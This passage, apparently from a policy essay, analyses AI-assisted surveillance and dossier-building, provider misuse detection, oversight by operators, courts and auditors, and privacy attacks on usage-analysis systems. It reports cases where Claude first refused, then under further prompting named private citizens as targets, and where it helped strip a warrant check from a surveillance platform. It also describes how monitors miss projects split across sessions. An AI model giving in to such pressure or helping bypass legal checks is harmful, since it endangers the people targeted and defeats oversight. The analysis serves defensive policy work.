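Providers have nevertheless caught some large projects. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes surveillance operations the company found and stopped between January and July 2026. In one, a single operator seems to have done the work of a team of analysts for a Chinese religious affairs office. The operator had Claude turn sources in several languages into dossiers on Catholic cardinals, Taiwanese church leaders, Tibetan Buddhists and Falun Gong members. Some targets were private citizens. The dossiers recorded birthplaces, immigration dates and social media accounts, and their standard template also covered scandals and anything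 else officials could use as leverage.

Another case is closer to the exposure of US bases in the Iran war than any of the press reports. A user linked to Iran had Claude help collect and analyse public data on US naval forces in the region in order to recommend targets. The material included ship and aircraft transponder codes, a list of websites that revealed naval movements, and a roster of personnel assembled from individually harmless captions on military photographs. Anthropic doesn't report that anyone used the result in an attack.

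The provider needed more than one account's history for some of these cases. It linked 16 accounts to two Iranian units that worked separately but fed the same central database of people under surveillance. One unit had analyzed 155,216 tweets and singled out 39 opposition accounts. Monitoring one account at a time might have caught some of the 16, but it couldn't have shown that they belonged to the same system.

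Evidence from outside the company is often important too. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* says that its investigators get leads from partners and public sources as well as from their own detection tools. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes matching the tactics a user had discussed to real online activity against Chinese dissidents. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that operators may use different companies' models at different stages. Each provider then sees only part of the project. Published reports can help connect the parts. In 2025 Anthropic exposed an influence operation, and its account enabled OpenAI to link the operation to an actor that OpenAI had disrupted the year before.

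Many users ask for a surveillance tool instead of a dossier, so the provider may never see a target's name. One user asked ChatGPT to help write a proposal for a system that would compare transport bookings with police records, to warn of travel by people classed as "Uyghur-related" and high-risk. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes another user who wanted a concept for software that would collect posts by "key persons" and send alerts. The model replied with about 500 words of general advice on storing data. A monitor that looked for someone's address next to their weekly routine would have flagged neither conversation.

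Banning an account can achieve little once the system it helped design is running, as a case in Mali shows. A consultant used Claude to design a platform for the state intelligence service. The platform covers roughly 25 million SIM cards and writes a dossier on any phone number. Anthropic banned the account, but the platform was already running on the service's own computers with other models. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) quotes Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, as saying that other users have also moved to open models when the safeguards got in their way. A ban can still slow them down and deprive them of a better model.

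These reports show that detection is possible, but not how often it succeeds, because nobody can count the projects that a provider missed. The company selected the most notable cases and has an interest in looking vigilant, but it also reported failures. When one user asked for a weekly report on suppressing unrest, Claude refused, then gave in to further prompting and named ten private citizens as targets for official "control". In another case, Claude went along with the work over many sessions and no safeguard intervened.

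Figures on wrongful bans are just as hard to interpret. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives 11.4 million banned accounts for January to June 2026, nearly eight times the 1.45 million Anthropic reported for the previous six months. Users filed 398,000 appeals, and the company reversed 42,000 bans, which is 11 per cent of the appeals but 0.4 per cent of the bans. The true share of mistakes is probably in between, since many people don't appeal, and those who know they broke the rules have less reason to. The figures cover every kind of violation, from spam to living in an unsupported country, so they don't measure how often the company mistakes a researcher for a spy.

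### The organisation running the agent

Suppose a security consultancy runs the agent and its employee Tom gave the agent the task. The consultancy knows who Tom is and which client he is supposed to be working for, and it can watch the whole process. Lahjouji and Colaco stress that sensitive information passes through an agent's queries, intermediate results, memory and messages to other agents long before any final answer. They rank inference across sessions as one of the two least protected risks. In the Whitlock project, the consultancy could find the evidence in the agent's notes, where her address from the first session appears next to her choir practice from the second.

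The consultancy has better evidence than any other observer before the harm occurs, and it can act on it by stopping the task or asking Tom to explain. But it has to look at the right records. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where thirty experts warned that a supervisor may see only the final output when the important step happened earlier, and that another company may hold the logs. They also argued that oversight requires the authority and practical ability to intervene. A manager who receives a polished timetable at the end of the day lacks the background to question it and has little time to do so.

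All this assumes that the organisation wants to prevent harm. The Chinese religious affairs office wanted its dossiers, and a state security bureau wrote a manual on how to use AI for such work. Close supervision made these operations more efficient. If Tom's firm has accepted money to intimidate Whitlock, its ability to see the project clearly doesn't protect anyone.

### An auditor or a court

A court gets involved last but can see the most evidence, because it can order the consultancy, the model provider and the property register to hand over their records. From these it can reconstruct a project that each of them saw only in part. It can then award damages, order the timetable destroyed or send someone to prison. It can't recover what the parties have deleted, and it may have no power over a provider abroad or a model on someone's laptop.

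A court also needs somebody to bring a case, and Whitlock doesn't know the timetable exists. She may learn of it only when a stranger is waiting outside the choir's rehearsal hall. In Mali, the law required a court order for some of the records that the surveillance platform used. At the operator's request, Claude's user removed the warrant check from the component that writes the dossiers, so the requests never reached a judge who could refuse them.

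An auditor with regular access doesn't have to wait for a complaint. Suppose the consultancy produces 1,000 dossiers a year, of which five are abusive, and an auditor reads 50 chosen at random. The chance that the sample includes at least one of the five is about 23 per cent:

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.23

That is too low to protect any particular target, though it might be enough to worry Tom. The auditor would do better to pick dossiers that cover private individuals or contain a home address, since a random sample will be mostly routine work.

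### The journalist and the stalker

A journalist, rather than a stalker, might have started the Whitlock project. If she suspects that Whitlock is secretly meeting a property developer after work, she needs to know where Whitlock goes in the evenings. Her agent would open the same pages as a stalker's agent, possibly in the same order, and write a similar timetable.

Isak and Dressman argue that monitors should give less weight to users' stated intentions, because anyone can claim a respectable purpose, and more to what users have obtained. This is good advice for detecting fake login pages. In aggregation, it identifies people who have obtained an official's routine, who could include both a journalist and a stalker. The monitor can flag these people, but a reviewer still has to decide whether each one is more like the journalist or the stalker.

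Asking users to declare a purpose does little to separate them. Suppose 1,000 people ask for officials' evening routines. 980 of them have a legitimate reason and state it, and 20 intend harm, of whom 16 make up a legitimate reason. Rejecting everyone who gives no acceptable reason leaves 996 people, including the 16:

16 / 996 ≈ 1.6%

A user's declaration of purpose is more useful when somebody can check it. A newspaper can easily find out whether its reporter is working on a particular story. A model provider can't, and if it demanded press cards, it would shut out freelancers and anyone whose government decides who counts as a journalist. A false declaration can also serve as evidence later, which might discourage people with a job to lose from lying.

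Reviewing the combined output before release, as the compilation rule does, seems more promising because the reviewer judges the thing that could do harm. The journalist mostly wants to know on which past evenings Whitlock and the developer were in the same place, while the stalker wants to know where she will be next Monday and whether she will be alone. A reviewer could release the dates of past events and withhold her route home. This won't always work, because the journalist may want to approach Whitlock in person, and a stalker can predict where she will be next Monday from where she was on the last ten. Still, most reporters would lose little, and the stalker would have to do part of the work himself.

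Reading a 12,800-word dossier for such a review takes a person nearly an hour. At the $72 an hour that private investigators charged in the experiment by Paleka and colleagues, that adds over $60 to a dossier that costs $100. The extra cost would restore some practical obscurity by making it expensive again to profile 100,000 people, but it would also make a provider or consultancy reluctant to pay for the review. An AI reviewer is far cheaper but brings back the false alarms. Any reviewer, human or AI, could miss something like the date ranges that exposed one volunteer's infidelity.

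Retained logs are consulted only after something has gone wrong, but they may then be the only way to distinguish legitimate from harmful use. They can show that one user stopped after finding three dinners with the developer, while another went on to ask which streets near the choir are badly lit.

### Monitoring is aggregation too

To look for patterns across sessions and accounts, a provider has to aggregate its own users' conversations, which is an obvious objection to doing it. People ask AI models about their illnesses, debts and marriages. A file that connects one person's questions over a year could reveal more than Whitlock's timetable does, and a government could demand it. Kagan's worry in *Chatrie* about a database that covers everyone at every hour also applies. False alarms add to the loss of privacy. In the base-rate example, the provider flags about 100,000 harmless sessions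 a day, so if people check them all, they read about 36 million harmless conversations a year.

Logs raise the same problem. The record of the Whitlock project contains her address and routine, so anyone who steals it has the timetable without needing an agent. Jenkins and colleagues call this a paradox, because the records that make an agent accountable can also become surveillance. They suggest keeping audit trails in layers, showing each reader only the parts they are entitled to see, and keeping routine data and evidence for different lengths of time. For example, the consultancy could keep a list of who asked for what and when, and lock away the contents until a court asks for them.

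Providers reply that they can study how people use AI without reading individual conversations. The best-documented system is Anthropic's Clio, now called Anthropic Insights. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, describe how it works:

1. A small language model summarises what each user wanted, leaving out names and other identifying details.
2. Software groups similar summaries and discards small groups, for instance those with fewer than 50 conversations.
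3. A larger model writes a title and a short description for each remaining group.
4. Another model scores the description for privacy, and the system withholds any that fall short.

In August 2026, Anthropic presented a pilot that let outside researchers run studies with the system. The company also commissioned a privacy audit, in which the testers failed to re-identify anyone.

Annamalai and colleagues are less confident. They ran their own copy of the system on invented medical conversations mixed with real ones. Their attacker knew a patient's age, sex and one symptom, and could add conversations to the data. The attacker recovered the patient's medical history in up to 65 per cent of cases and was almost never wrong, though fewer patients were vulnerable in larger datasets. Anthropic questioned how feasible the attack would be in practice but acknowledged the risk. The researchers replied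 that Anthropic's audit hadn't considered an outsider who learns about a planned study and adds conversations to it. They want formal guarantees because a series of plausible filters can all fail at once.

*Urania* (2025) describes a system that gives such a guarantee through differential privacy. So far, the guarantee covers individual conversations rather than everything a user has written. Privacy losses add up across conversations, so someone who has fifty conversations about the same illness could lose up to fifty times the stated limit.

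The larger problem with the reply is that usage analysis can't find the person who is following Whitlock. It can show a provider that requests for officials' routines have tripled since the spring, but it deliberately removes identities and discards small groups, so it misses a stalker working alone. To stop him, the provider has to connect particular sessions to a particular account, which is what the objection describes.

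The provider can limit how often it opens an account's history. Anonymous analysis could show which kinds of project deserve attention, and an automatic check could look for those in individual sessions. The provider would open an account's history only after an alert, record who opened it and why, and delete it after a set period if nothing was wrong. This would miss any project whose individual sessions all look innocent, such as the one that gathered details of Whitlock's choir, races and address. To catch that project, the provider would have to keep at least a list of what each user has collected about other people, even for the hundreds of users who were only angry about the stadium.
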